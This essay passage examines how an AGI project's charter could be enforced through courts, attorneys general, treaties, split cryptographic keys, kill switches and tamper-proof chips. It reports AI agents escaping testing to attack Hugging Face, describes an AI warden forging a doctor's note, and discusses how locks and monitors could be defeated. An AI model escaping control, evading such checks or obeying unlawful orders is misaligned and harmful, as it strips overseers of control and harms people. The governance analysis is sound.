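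Goldman (2005), who discloses that he wanted the gallery to move closer to his apartment, follows the Barnes Foundation case in *Just What the Doctor Ordered?*. In January 2004 Judge Stanley Ott allowed the board to expand, treating this as an administrative change under the doctrine of deviation. For the move, he required clear and convincing evidence that it was "the least drastic deviation" that would stabilise the foundation, and he told the trustees to find out whether they could raise $50 million by selling other property. He approved the move that December, after six days of hearings. The new building opened in 2012 and recreates the old galleries, with the paintings in the same arrangement.

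Ott's tests were good, but the evidence was one-sided. Pennsylvania's attorney general, whose job included protecting the public's interest in charities, backed the move before the hearings began. Ott complained that the attorney general's office merely sat beside the foundation's lawyers, "cheering on its witnesses". A group of students opposed the move but had no right to appeal. Goldman considers this a structural bias in favour of deviating from a donor's terms. Trustees claim to speak for the dead donor, so often nobody is left to argue against them.

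The donors also helped create the necessity that justified the move. The foundation was short of money, but it had to move to get theirs only because they had made that a condition. Goldman thinks the trustees probably wouldn't have asked to move otherwise. OpenAI's funding terms put similar pressure on its directors in 2025, so an AGI charter should not let a funder's conditions count as proof that a change is necessary.

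The two courts reached different results partly because Marin could still use Buck's money, while the Barnes Foundation was going broke. They also classified the donors' instructions differently. The Buck court treated Marin as part of the purpose, but Judge Ott treated Lower Merion as a detail, even though Barnes's statement of purposes named the township. Founders can make such rulings more predictable by marking each clause as an end or a means and stating that courts should treat any unmarked clause as an end.

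### Changed circumstances in treaties

If several governments set up an AGI project by treaty, Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply. It allows a state to leave a treaty because of a change of circumstances only if the change is fundamental, the parties did not foresee it, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. A state can't rely on a change that results from its own breach.

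Hungary tested this rule when it tried to end a 1977 treaty that committed it and Czechoslovakia to building dams on the Danube. It stopped work in 1989 and declared the treaty terminated in May 1992, citing the end of communism, the project's declining economic value and new environmental knowledge. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice held that these changes had not radically transformed the treaty's obligations and that the treaty already let the parties adjust the project by negotiation. Hungary also argued that the joint investment had become impossible, but the court answered that, if so, this was because Hungary hadn't done most of its share of the work.

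The court appears never to have accepted a plea of changed circumstances. In a rare success for the plea, the European Community suspended trade concessions to Yugoslavia in 1991 as the country broke up in war, and the Community's own court upheld the suspension in 1998. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a note about leaving an energy treaty, describes the rule as well established but available only in exceptional circumstances.

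### Wealth and power that nobody expected

An AGI project could face the Buck Trust's problem on a much larger scale. Suppose a charter promises 10% of profits to countries outside the project, and the founders expect profits of about $10 billion. If profits reach $10 trillion, both sides could rightly say that circumstances have changed. The members may say they never meant to give away $1 trillion, and the recipients may say they would never have settled for so small a share.

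Founders can use a formula to plan for growth without needing a court. The charter could promise outsiders 10% of the first $100 billion and 50% of everything above that, which would give them about $5 trillion of the $10 trillion. OpenAI's original cap on investors' profits worked in a similar way, until the company dropped it.

Growth in the project's power is harder to handle with a formula. Leaders whose project has pulled far ahead will say that limits written for a small laboratory can't sensibly apply to an organisation on which a country's defence depends. Circumstances will have changed by then, so a change in circumstances would be useless as the only test for relaxing the limits.

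Dale suggests that Buck's lawyers could have avoided trouble by adding that the restriction applied whatever the estate was worth. An AGI charter could likewise say that its founders anticipated the project might become richer and stronger than any government, and wrote the limits for that case. Section 412's main test and Article 62 both require a change that the parties did not anticipate. If the charter's escape clause had the same requirement, leaders could not use the project's lead as a reason to loosen the limits.

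This requirement would have weakened one of OpenAI's arguments. Altman justified dropping the profit cap by pointing to the number of competitors, but OpenAI had already anticipated a race between AGI projects in its 2018 Charter, written a year before the cap. The need for more capital was a better argument, though under Ott's test the company would also have had to show that no smaller change could raise the money.

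### Designing the escape clause

If founders adopt a charter with no escape clause, sensible people may eventually break it, as the delegates in Philadelphia did with the Articles of Confederation. Once everyone agrees that a rule is absurd, few will punish a leader who ignores it, and a leader who gets away with ignoring one rule may try another.

An escape clause can give leaders a reason to ask permission before breaking a rule. Suppose a rule has become harmful, the project would gain 50 by ignoring it, and outsiders would respond with damage of 30 on average. Breaking the rule leaves the project 20 ahead, so the leadership breaks it. Now suppose a tribunal would lift the rule on request, after a delay that reduces the gain to 40. Asking is now the better choice, so the leadership asks. If the rule is sound and the tribunal would refuse, breaking it still leaves the project 20 ahead,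 and the clause doesn't help.

If leaders control the way out of a mission, they can abandon it without breaking the charter. OpenAI's 2026 principles are an example. The San Francisco Foundation's power to vary a gift was stricter, because a single member could block its use. But Buck's lawyer testified that he had not known about the power and would not have recommended the foundation if he had. An AGI project's founders should therefore check the internal rules of any guardian they appoint, as well as the charter.

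An outside tribunal should decide, as it should for unamendable clauses, but the Barnes case shows that an independent judge isn't enough if nobody argues the other side. A charter could require the tribunal to appoint an opponent for every petition at the project's expense, even if a public official joins the case.

The burden of proof should rest on whoever wants to loosen a limit, as it does under Article 62. Ott's standard of clear and convincing evidence is reasonable if the petitioner must also open its records to the opponent. The test in the charter should be whether keeping the rule would defeat its purpose. Goldman points out that a newer American test is more permissive, requiring only that a change "further the purposes" of a trust. An AGI project's leaders could claim that of almost any change that brought in money or computing power.

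The tribunal should relax a restriction only as far as the new facts require. If a ban on sharing model weights prevents an allied government from repairing a security flaw, the tribunal could permit one supervised copy for 60 days and otherwise leave the ban in place. It could also end the exception early if the flaw turned out to be easier to fix than the leadership had said.

Leaders should not be able to petition on the basis of a change they caused, but a guardian or a member government should be able to. The treaty rule bars reliance only on changes that result from a breach. That is too narrow for an AGI project, because leaders could lawfully sign a funding deal that makes a limit unaffordable. But barring everyone from relying on changes the project caused could be too broad, because if its own researchers invent an algorithm that makes a computing threshold meaningless, somebody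 has to be able to update the threshold.

The charter also has to restrict repeat petitions to loosen a limit, because the leadership needs to win only once. If a tribunal wrongly grants 5% of bad petitions and the leadership files one every year, the chance that at least one is granted within 20 years is 64%. With one petition every five years, it falls to about 19%. Petitions to tighten a limit don't need the same restriction and should face a lower burden of proof, since unexpected power is usually a better reason for stricter oversight than for less.

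The hardest part of adapting the courts' approach is making it fast enough. The Buck case took two and a half years from petition to ruling, and the Barnes case more than two, which is far too long if AI is advancing quickly. The rule should stay in force while the tribunal decides. The tribunal could grant temporary relief within days, but only when it can fully reverse the effects. For example, it could let the project exceed a spending limit, but it could never let the project release model weights.

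## Who outside the project could enforce the charter?

A tribunal can rule only on cases brought by someone with standing, the legal right to bring a particular matter to court. Courts usually grant it to people whose own money or rights are at stake. OpenAI's Charter promises to benefit all of humanity, but if the company broke that promise, a teacher in Nairobi could not sue, because her loss would be the same as everybody else's. Nobody can enforce a promise to everyone unless the law or the charter gives someone that power.

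### The candidates

| Possible enforcer | What it can do | Why it may not act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State attorney general | Investigate, sue over charitable assets, object to a restructuring | The project may be a large local employer |
| Donor | Sue over the conditions of a gift | The conditions may be vague or unwritten |
| Stockholders of a public benefit corporation | Sue the directors for ignoring the public benefit | They may profit from the breach |
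| Named enforcer of a purpose trust | Sue the trustees | The trust document may name an insider |
| Trust protector | Replace a trustee or veto a change without going to court | The founders may have picked a friend |
| Holder of a golden share | Veto certain decisions | It can trade the veto away |
| Foundation regulator | Refuse changes to the charter, remove directors | It supervises only foundations in its own country |
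| Foreign state under a treaty | Sue in an international court, withhold supplies | It may want good relations with the host state |

A charity has no owners to complain if its directors misuse its money, so American states give that job to their attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The attorney general is therefore the closest thing to a legal representative for people outside the project, such as the teacher in Nairobi.

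In California, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust until 1964, when the state's Supreme Court let trustees and others with a "special interest" sue as well. The court thought it impractical to rely on one official, but it also wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public. In 2005, a California court let a donor sue after UCLA failed to hire anyone qualified for a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor had paid for.

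Stockholders can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its stated purpose only if they together own at least 2% of its shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. OpenAI filed for a listing in June 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). At that valuation, plaintiffs would need about $17 billion in shares before the listing and $2 million after it. A safety charity could therefore buy enough shares to sue once a company is public. But Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would approve the decision, so the charity would probably lose all but the most extreme cases.

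Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves a goal and has no beneficiaries who could sue, so its founding document has to say who may enforce it. In 2023, the lawyers who helped draft the document said that the company and groups of long-term stockholders with large enough stakes could do so. The trust is supposed to restrain these same parties, so they have more reason to sue trustees for being too strict than for being too lax. A future project could also name an outside enforcer, such as a foreign university.

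A golden share is a single share that carries a veto. The British government kept one in Jaguar when it privatised the carmaker in 1984. The share stopped anyone from buying more than 15% of the company until the end of 1990. When Ford wanted to buy Jaguar in 1989, the government gave up the veto a year early. Founders who issue a golden share should therefore say whether its holder may waive it, and for what reasons.

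In Denmark, a permanent regulator enforces foundations' charters. Foundations control many large Danish companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, in which a foundation has about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes. The regulator can remove a foundation's board members, and the board can't change the charter without the regulator's consent. An American attorney general, by contrast, usually steps in after a complaint or a proposed deal. An AGI project could incorporate in a country with such a regulator, but the regulator would struggle to supervise laboratories abroad.

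A treaty can give standing to states that have not been harmed themselves. When The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, the International Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that any party to the convention could bring such a case. That precedent fits a charter that makes promises to all of humanity. MacAskill's draft treaty could let any member sue over any breach, if the members accept the court's jurisdiction in advance.

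### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

OpenAI's restructuring gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California unusual bargaining power, because either could have sued to block it. Delaware spent more than a year on its review and hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser. In October 2025 both states agreed not to object, on similar conditions.

On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The safety committee stays with the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation. It can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The agreement with the California Department of Justice requires a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives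 the same information as its directors.

The states did less about the overlap between the two boards. The Foundation had a year to ensure that at least one director besides Kolter served only on the Foundation's board. The other directors may serve on both boards if they take annual training on their separate duties. Most of the company's directors must be independent of management, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

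California's 21-day notice period for certain major changes doesn't start until the Foundation's notice contains all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. The company's senior managers must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. But the attorney general can't veto a change and would have to persuade a court to stop it.

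Not For Private Gain welcomed the conditions on safety but identified several gaps. The committee's exact powers depend on a September 2024 document that isn't public. The duty to put the mission first doesn't expressly cover lobbying, where profit and the mission may also conflict. Two-thirds of the shareholders can dismiss up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months, so they could remove directors they think take the mission too seriously.

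The attorneys general supervise charities, so most of their power over the company depends on the Foundation's control of it. If the Foundation's directors gave up its special shares, both the Foundation and the attorneys general would lose some of that power. California's agreement has a similar weakness, because although OpenAI can't withdraw on its own, OpenAI and a future attorney general could end the agreement without anyone else's consent.

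OpenAI's 2026 principles leave out the 2018 Charter's promise to stand aside for a careful rival. Delaware required the company to use the Charter's principles, so it has grounds to ask whether the promise still applies. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. He left its board in 2018 and sued in August 2024, alleging that Altman and his colleagues had turned a charity into a business for their own profit. Three of his 26 original claims sought to recover money for the nonprofit itself. OpenAI (2026) noted in a court filing that the judge had dismissed those claims because Musk lacked standing to sue on the nonprofit's behalf.

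Musk's claim as a donor lasted longer. OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to dismiss it before trial, arguing that he had no standing and that there was no charitable trust to enforce. It also argued that he had lost any interest in the money by giving it through intermediaries. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both standing arguments in January 2026. Her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* relied on a modern restatement of trust law that lets the person who sets up a charitable trust enforce it. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she wrote that ruling against donors who use intermediaries would leave many charitable trusts without enforcement.

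Musk's standing to sue still depended on whether his donations had created a trust. He said he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had set no conditions. The law professor Geeta Kohli Tewari told Fortune (2025) that a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from converting "without a binding legal contract". Founders can avoid this dispute by having every large donor sign a short agreement that states the conditions and the donor's right to sue over them.

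The jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not decide who was right. After a three-week trial in May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The time limit was three years, and he had complained publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI had become "the opposite of open". The verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer promised an appeal.

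A charter could let rivals sue to enforce it, on the condition that any money they won would go to the mission. Rivals can afford the lawyers, and their complaints can be true whatever their motives. OpenAI called Musk's lawsuit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk had wanted control of OpenAI, and he launched his own AI company, xAI, about a year and a half before he sued. But he was asking the court to send as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit.

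The time limit for suing is a serious problem for any charter because projects tend to change gradually. OpenAI moved its staff and technology in 2019, licensed a model exclusively to Microsoft in 2020 and changed its structure again in 2025. A guardian who waits to see whether each step matters may run out of time to challenge the first. Delaware lets parties to a written contract worth at least $100,000 agree on a limit of up to 20 years, and founders should do so.

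### The year after the agreement

In October 2026 the *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by campaigners, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's trust, about six weeks before its deadline to have a second director who serves only on its own board. Two bankers who joined in July sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. The campaigners also complain that Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on safety, shortly before the worst incident of the year.

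In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the public internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards.

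The suit's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that endangers the community as a whole), not charity law. Bonta could use the same theories against any company, and he probably finds it easier to argue that OpenAI endangered the public than that its directors betrayed their mission. He wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits from its risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Such orders could make OpenAI safer, but nuisance law can't make a company keep a charter's promises to share its wealth or stand aside for a rival, so those promises still need an enforcer.

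The defendants include the Foundation. Its safety committee has authority over how OpenAI develops and releases models, so it had authority over the testing. Nobody outside knows what the committee knew about the tests or whether it tried to stop them.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It says it has since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions, and that it will keep working with Bonta's office. The court has not yet ruled on any of this.

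### How a guardian learns, and who pays it

According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. If that's right, a guardian who relied on the company's own reports would not have known either. By then, Bonta's office had been entitled to quarterly meetings for nine months. It served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. But OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

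Musk's failed lawsuit revealed more about OpenAI's early years than a regulator is likely to learn in a meeting. His lawyers obtained the private notes of Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, who wrote in 2017 that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". Guardians should be able to demand internal documents like these without having to sue.

Watchdogs with no legal powers can help too, especially if the breach is a missing document. In September the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone can see when a public report is missing, so a charter should require the project to publish many of its reports.

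The leadership faces a penalty for a breach only if the guardian notices it, decides to act and then wins. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 70% and 60%, the leadership would face a penalty for only 21% of breaches. If better access raised the chance of noticing to 90%, that figure would rise to about 38%. Adding a second guardian with the same chances as the first would help almost as much, but only if the two didn't depend on the same information.

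Guardians also need money that the leadership can't cut off. Under the 2025 agreement, the Foundation pays for the attorney general's experts only when they review major changes that require notice. The state pays for day-to-day oversight. If a guardian needed $100 million a year for engineers, lawyers and computing, an endowment paying out 4% a year would have to hold $2.5 billion, about 0.3% of OpenAI's valuation in June 2026.

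Young projects can't spare much cash for a guardian and may offer it shares instead. But a guardian who owns shares gains when the project grows faster. Not For Private Gain raises this concern about the OpenAI Foundation, which will receive extra shares if the share price rises far enough, and whose committee decides whether to halt a release. Founders would do better to give the guardian a fixed fraction of the cash from each fundraising round.

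### Who guards the guardian?

An outside enforcer may come to share the interests of the project it oversees. The California agreement opens by citing OpenAI's thousands of jobs in the state, its contribution of more than $1 billion a year to the economy and the taxes it will pay. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in the state among the concessions Bonta won. An official whose state has that much to lose may hesitate to act, though Bonta sued OpenAI less than 13 months later, and two attorneys general are harder to win over than one.

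Voters choose both attorneys general, so OpenAI can't dismiss them, but it could support their opponents. An appointed guardian could serve a single long term, like the charter's judges, and be removable only by a court for misconduct. The charter should also name an outside body to fill any vacancy within, say, 30 days, because leaders could otherwise block enforcement by leaving the post empty.

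In 1931, the Weimar jurists Carl Schmitt and Hans Kelsen disagreed about who should enforce a constitution. In *The Guardian of the Constitution*, Schmitt argued that constitutional disputes were too political for judges, and that the president should protect the constitution because the whole people elected him and he stood above the parties. Kelsen replied that the constitution had to restrain the president too, and that nobody should judge his own case. He admitted that judges also make political choices, but argued that a constitutional court doesn't compete with the government for power.

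Events supported Kelsen. In July 1932 President Hindenburg used his emergency powers to depose the government of Prussia, the largest German state, and Schmitt helped defend this in court. Six months later Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor. Founders who keep the final say over their own charter while they run the project are asking others to trust them as Schmitt trusted Hindenburg.

Kelsen's answer still leaves no one to guard the court. Founders can limit the damage a bad guardian could do by letting guardians inspect the project, sue it and halt it, but not direct it. Such a guardian could then cause expensive delays, but it couldn't take control of the AI. If several guardians each had the right to sue, one captured guardian couldn't excuse a breach on its own.

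### When the guardian is a government

Most of these guardians depend on a state, because only a state can send police to a data centre. But the state may want the project's power for itself. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so, and he gave them back. That precedent is encouraging, but Truman wanted to keep the mills running, whereas a government that seized an AGI project could gain a lasting advantage over its own courts and voters.

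A charter that lets the government take over the project after a breach gives officials a reason to claim that one occurred. The penalty should therefore be something that doesn't benefit the government, such as a halt to training or new directors appointed by other countries, and an independent tribunal should decide whether there was a breach. These rules wouldn't stop a determined government, but they would make a seizure plainly unlawful, and the judges, staff and allies asked to accept it would know that.

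International courts are even weaker against a powerful host state. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed Security Council resolutions that called on it to comply.

A government might also want to enforce the charter but be unable to. If its army, police and tax office all relied on the project's AI, officials trying to shut the project down would need the project's cooperation to do their own jobs. They might discover this only after a court had ruled. A charter could require a yearly drill in which officials halt one of the project's data centres without its leaders' help and run essential services for a day without its AI. If they failed, they would still have time to reduce their dependence.

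A state strong enough to enforce the charter against a project far ahead of its rivals could probably also seize the project, so founders can't remove that risk by choosing the right government. Several governments could share enforcement, so that the others could act if the host state tried to seize the project. But threats such as withholding chip-making machines work only until the project's AI can design and build replacements. After that, the other governments will be able to do little besides sue.

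## Can hardware and cryptography enforce the charter?

A government's threat to withhold chip-making machines depends on the project's leaders minding the loss, and leaders who break a legal rule may face a penalty afterwards. A technical lock works even if they don't mind the consequences, because it leaves them with a file they can't read or chips that won't run. This is what Patell and Guest mean by a "foreclosure guarantee".

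In the compliance condition, a lock lowers *G*, the gain from a breach. In an earlier example, leaders who had pulled far ahead stood to gain 60 by breaking a rule and expected 15 in damage, so they broke it. If a lock cut their chance of success to 20%, and outsiders responded to a failed attempt as they would to a successful one, the average gain would fall to 12, less than the damage, and the leaders would keep the rule. But a project that is far ahead also has the best AI for defeating locks, so its chance of success might rise above 20%.

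### Splitting the key among nine governments

Forethought's note on an international project proposes that, if technically feasible, the project should encrypt its model weights and give each of the nine founding members a part. Nobody could decrypt the weights unless two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) agreed. A footnote in another copy of the note, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method Adi Shamir published in 1979.

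The simplest version needs two holders to recover a secret number. If the number is 7, the person splitting it draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives Japan the point (1, 10), Canada (2, 13) and Germany (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see where it crosses the axis. One alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. A version that requires six holders uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Weights are very large files, so engineers would normally encrypt them with a short key and split only the key.

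Five parts of the key are no more use than none, so any four founders can block access by withholding theirs. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, for example, could together stop the other five from opening the weights. The United States would hold only one part, despite having 52% of the votes.

The same arithmetic makes the key fragile, because if the founders lose four parts, nobody can ever decrypt the weights. The table assumes, for illustration, that each part has an independent 5% chance of being lost.

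| Parts needed, out of nine | Founders who can block together | Chance of losing access for good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 0.003% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.06% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 9 | 1 | 37% |

Six seems sensible, although a war or a large cyberattack could destroy several parts at once. Governments could keep backups, but each backup would give spies another chance to steal a part.

Even experts can lose cryptographic keys. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, had to void an online election because one of the three trustees lost his part of the decryption key, according to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog. Decryption required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. The association decided to repeat the vote with a two-of-three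 rule, which tolerates one lost key but lets two trustees collude.

Secret sharing protects weights in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Once six founders have released the key, whoever controls the machines can copy the decrypted weights and use them without asking the founders again. The weights are also readable during training. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but they are enormously slower. A split key is therefore most useful for models that the project has finished training and isn't using, such as one it considers too dangerous to deploy. For a model in daily use, the founders need some control over the machines.

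### Off-switches and scattered data centres

Forethought's note proposes spreading the data centres across the founding countries, with half in the United States, and giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches. The switches are there in case the United States takes full control of the data centres after the project creates AGI.

The note doesn't settle whether one founder could use the switch alone. If each of the nine had a 2% chance per year of halting the project by mistake or under pressure from a rival, the chance of at least one bad halt in a given year would be 17%. Requiring two founders to agree would cut this to about 1%, if their errors were independent, and any two worried governments could still stop the machines. Requiring two is probably the better rule for a halt lasting more than a few days.

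A stop signal also has to reach the chips, and the people in the building can block it by cutting the cable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires. The chips run only while they hold a valid licence, so the founders can stop them by not issuing the next one. With a 90-day licence, a halt could take 90 days to work. With a one-day licence, the chips would stop within a day, but a power cut at the office that issues licences could also halt the whole project.

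The United States might refuse to give foreign governments a switch for data centres on its soil. The footnotes describe a milder variant, credited to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. If ownership followed the founders' equity, the eight countries other than the United States would together own about 22% of the chips, and destroying those would slow the project without stopping it. They could do much more damage if they owned the half of the chips outside the United States.

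The chips' location matters more than who owns them on paper, because Japan could be sure of destroying chips in Osaka but not chips under American guard in Texas. The draft treaty would also let one ally host the entire half of the chips located outside the United States, which would leave the other seven founders with none on their own territory. A final version should give each founder a minimum share of the chips to host.

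### Chips that enforce agreed limits

Someone who seizes a data centre gets the chips, so it would help if the chips did not work for a thief. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going in and out. If somebody opens the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and could also destroy the chip. The processor could count the computation used to train a model and block a training run that exceeds a limit. It could also encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them. The six founders could then release their key to a list of sealed chips rather than to the people who run the building, which would close much of the gap in secret sharing.

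Chip owners can also bind themselves. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", rules that an owner places on its own chips for a fixed period and can't remove before the period ends. Other parties can check that the commitment is in force. This resembles Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, except that his crew could have untied him. A project could commit for a year not to train anything above a stated size, and promise to renew well before the year ends, so that a failure to renew would warn others.

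Someone still has to write the rules that the chips enforce. The chips would need regular updates to their built-in software, perhaps every three months, and would stop working without them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, considers who should sign the updates. If every major state must sign, each has a veto, and the state most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. If a supermajority of states is enough, they could slow down the kind of chip that one unpopular state relies on.

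A veto is also dangerous because all the chips lock if the states can't agree on an update. A state that had secretly defeated the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign and so disable everyone else's. The companion report proposes letting a majority, or some other fraction, of the states extend the old rules. But a small group with that power might sign a stricter update in public and an extension of the old rules in private, then keep using the old rules in a few of its data centres. One possible remedy is to make each state sign with a device that numbers every signature, so that the state can't issue two conflicting ones.

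The companion report also models when two rival powers would keep such an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each side, winning a race for AI dominance is worth *W*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If *d* is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and *c* is the chance that whoever cheats first would win, neither side gains by cheating as long as

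*W* × (1 − *d*) × *c* < 1

With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, the agreement holds if *c* is below about 74%. Between evenly matched rivals, chips that expose cheating quickly should keep *c* below that. But a power already far ahead might put *c*, its chance of winning, at 95%. With the same *W*, it would keep the agreement only if it thought *d*, the chance of catastrophe, was above about 30%. So the chips help most before a capability gap opens.

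States that can make chips could also leave gradually by going back to making ordinary ones. Developers could get around a size limit by combining smaller models into one large system, though Petrie and colleagues expect this to hurt performance. A chip also can't detect whether its owner is looking for a security flaw to repair it or to exploit it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes these devices as still conceptual and recommends pursuing simpler measures, such as expiring licences, in parallel. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible but that strong physical security and good verification could take several years. Existing chips already have some of the ingredients, including encryption and a limited ability to prove what they are running. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a national AGI project set up its own programme to develop such mechanisms.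 Founders may have to sign a charter before these mechanisms exist. If so, the charter should cap the size of the project's training runs until they do.

### Time-locks and the DAO

A software time-lock is a program that won't carry out a change until a set time after somebody has publicly filed it. Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, makes changes to its rules wait at least two days so that users who dislike a change can take their money out first. An AGI project could enforce its charter's waiting periods this way, with sealed chips that don't apply any new rule until 90 days after its filing. Somebody outside the project would have to own the machines that count the days, because leaders who run the server can change its clock.

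Cryptographers can also hide a message behind a calculation whose steps must run one after another, so adding more computers doesn't speed it up. In 1999 Ronald Rivest published a puzzle of this type that he meant to take 35 years, allowing for faster chips. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years. Founders who used this method to seal something until 2040 would have to predict how fast computing will improve, and an AGI project is the kind of organisation likely to make that prediction wrong.

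Blockchains are the most serious attempt so far to write code that nobody can override, because thousands of independent computers each keep the record and check the others. In the spring of 2016, investors put about $150 million of ether, Ethereum's currency, into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program with no managers. Its terms gave the code priority over any description of what it was supposed to do. On 17 June, someone exploited a flaw in the program and moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million, into a separate fund. The program's rules required the money to stay there for about a month.

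Ethereum's developers used that month to write a new version of the network's software, which moved the money to a place where investors could reclaim it. In an informal poll weighted by holdings, about 87% of the votes favoured the change, although holders of only around 5% of all ether voted. On 20 July most of the people who ran the network adopted the new version, which in effect undid the theft. A minority refused on principle and kept the old record going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

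The code was unstoppable only as long as the people running it chose not to change it. This is partly reassuring for a charter, because it shows that a community can fix a disastrous mistake in a lock if enough of its members agree. But Ethereum's developers had to persuade thousands of strangers in public, whereas an AGI project's leaders could install new software on their own machines overnight. If founders want a time-lock to bind the leadership, they should have universities, courts and governments in several countries run the computers that enforce it.

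The thief had also done only what the code allowed. A court would have asked what the investors meant, and could probably have found out easily. Founders who turn a clause into code lose the protection of a court that considers intent, unless they let a tribunal correct the code. That tribunal would need to be as independent as the charter's court.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse an order on principle or for fear of prosecution. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Law-Following AI* that "AI henchmen" would have neither reason to refuse. Such agents would be loyal to their bosses and care about the law only when breaking it might get the boss into trouble.

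In one of their examples, an AI prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. He could have sued a human warden, but in a state with strong legal immunity, he might have nobody to sue over the AI's decision.

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, to refuse illegal orders, and to bar agents that don't reliably refuse them from certain government jobs. Older proposals for law-abiding machines assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code. Current models can read the statutes, and could read a charter too.

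A charter-following AI would avoid the coordination problem that engineers face when considering a strike. Copies of the same model mostly respond alike, so a leader who gave an unlawful order could lose the whole AI workforce at once. But the leader could also regain it at once by retraining the model, so control over retraining matters more than the wording of the AI's instructions. The charter could extend the other locks to retraining, so that sealed chips would not run a modified model until six founders had signed for it.

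The AI also has to know whether an order breaks the charter, and leaders could falsely claim that the board had approved it. The board and the tribunal could sign their decisions cryptographically, so that the AI checks a signature instead of trusting whoever is typing.

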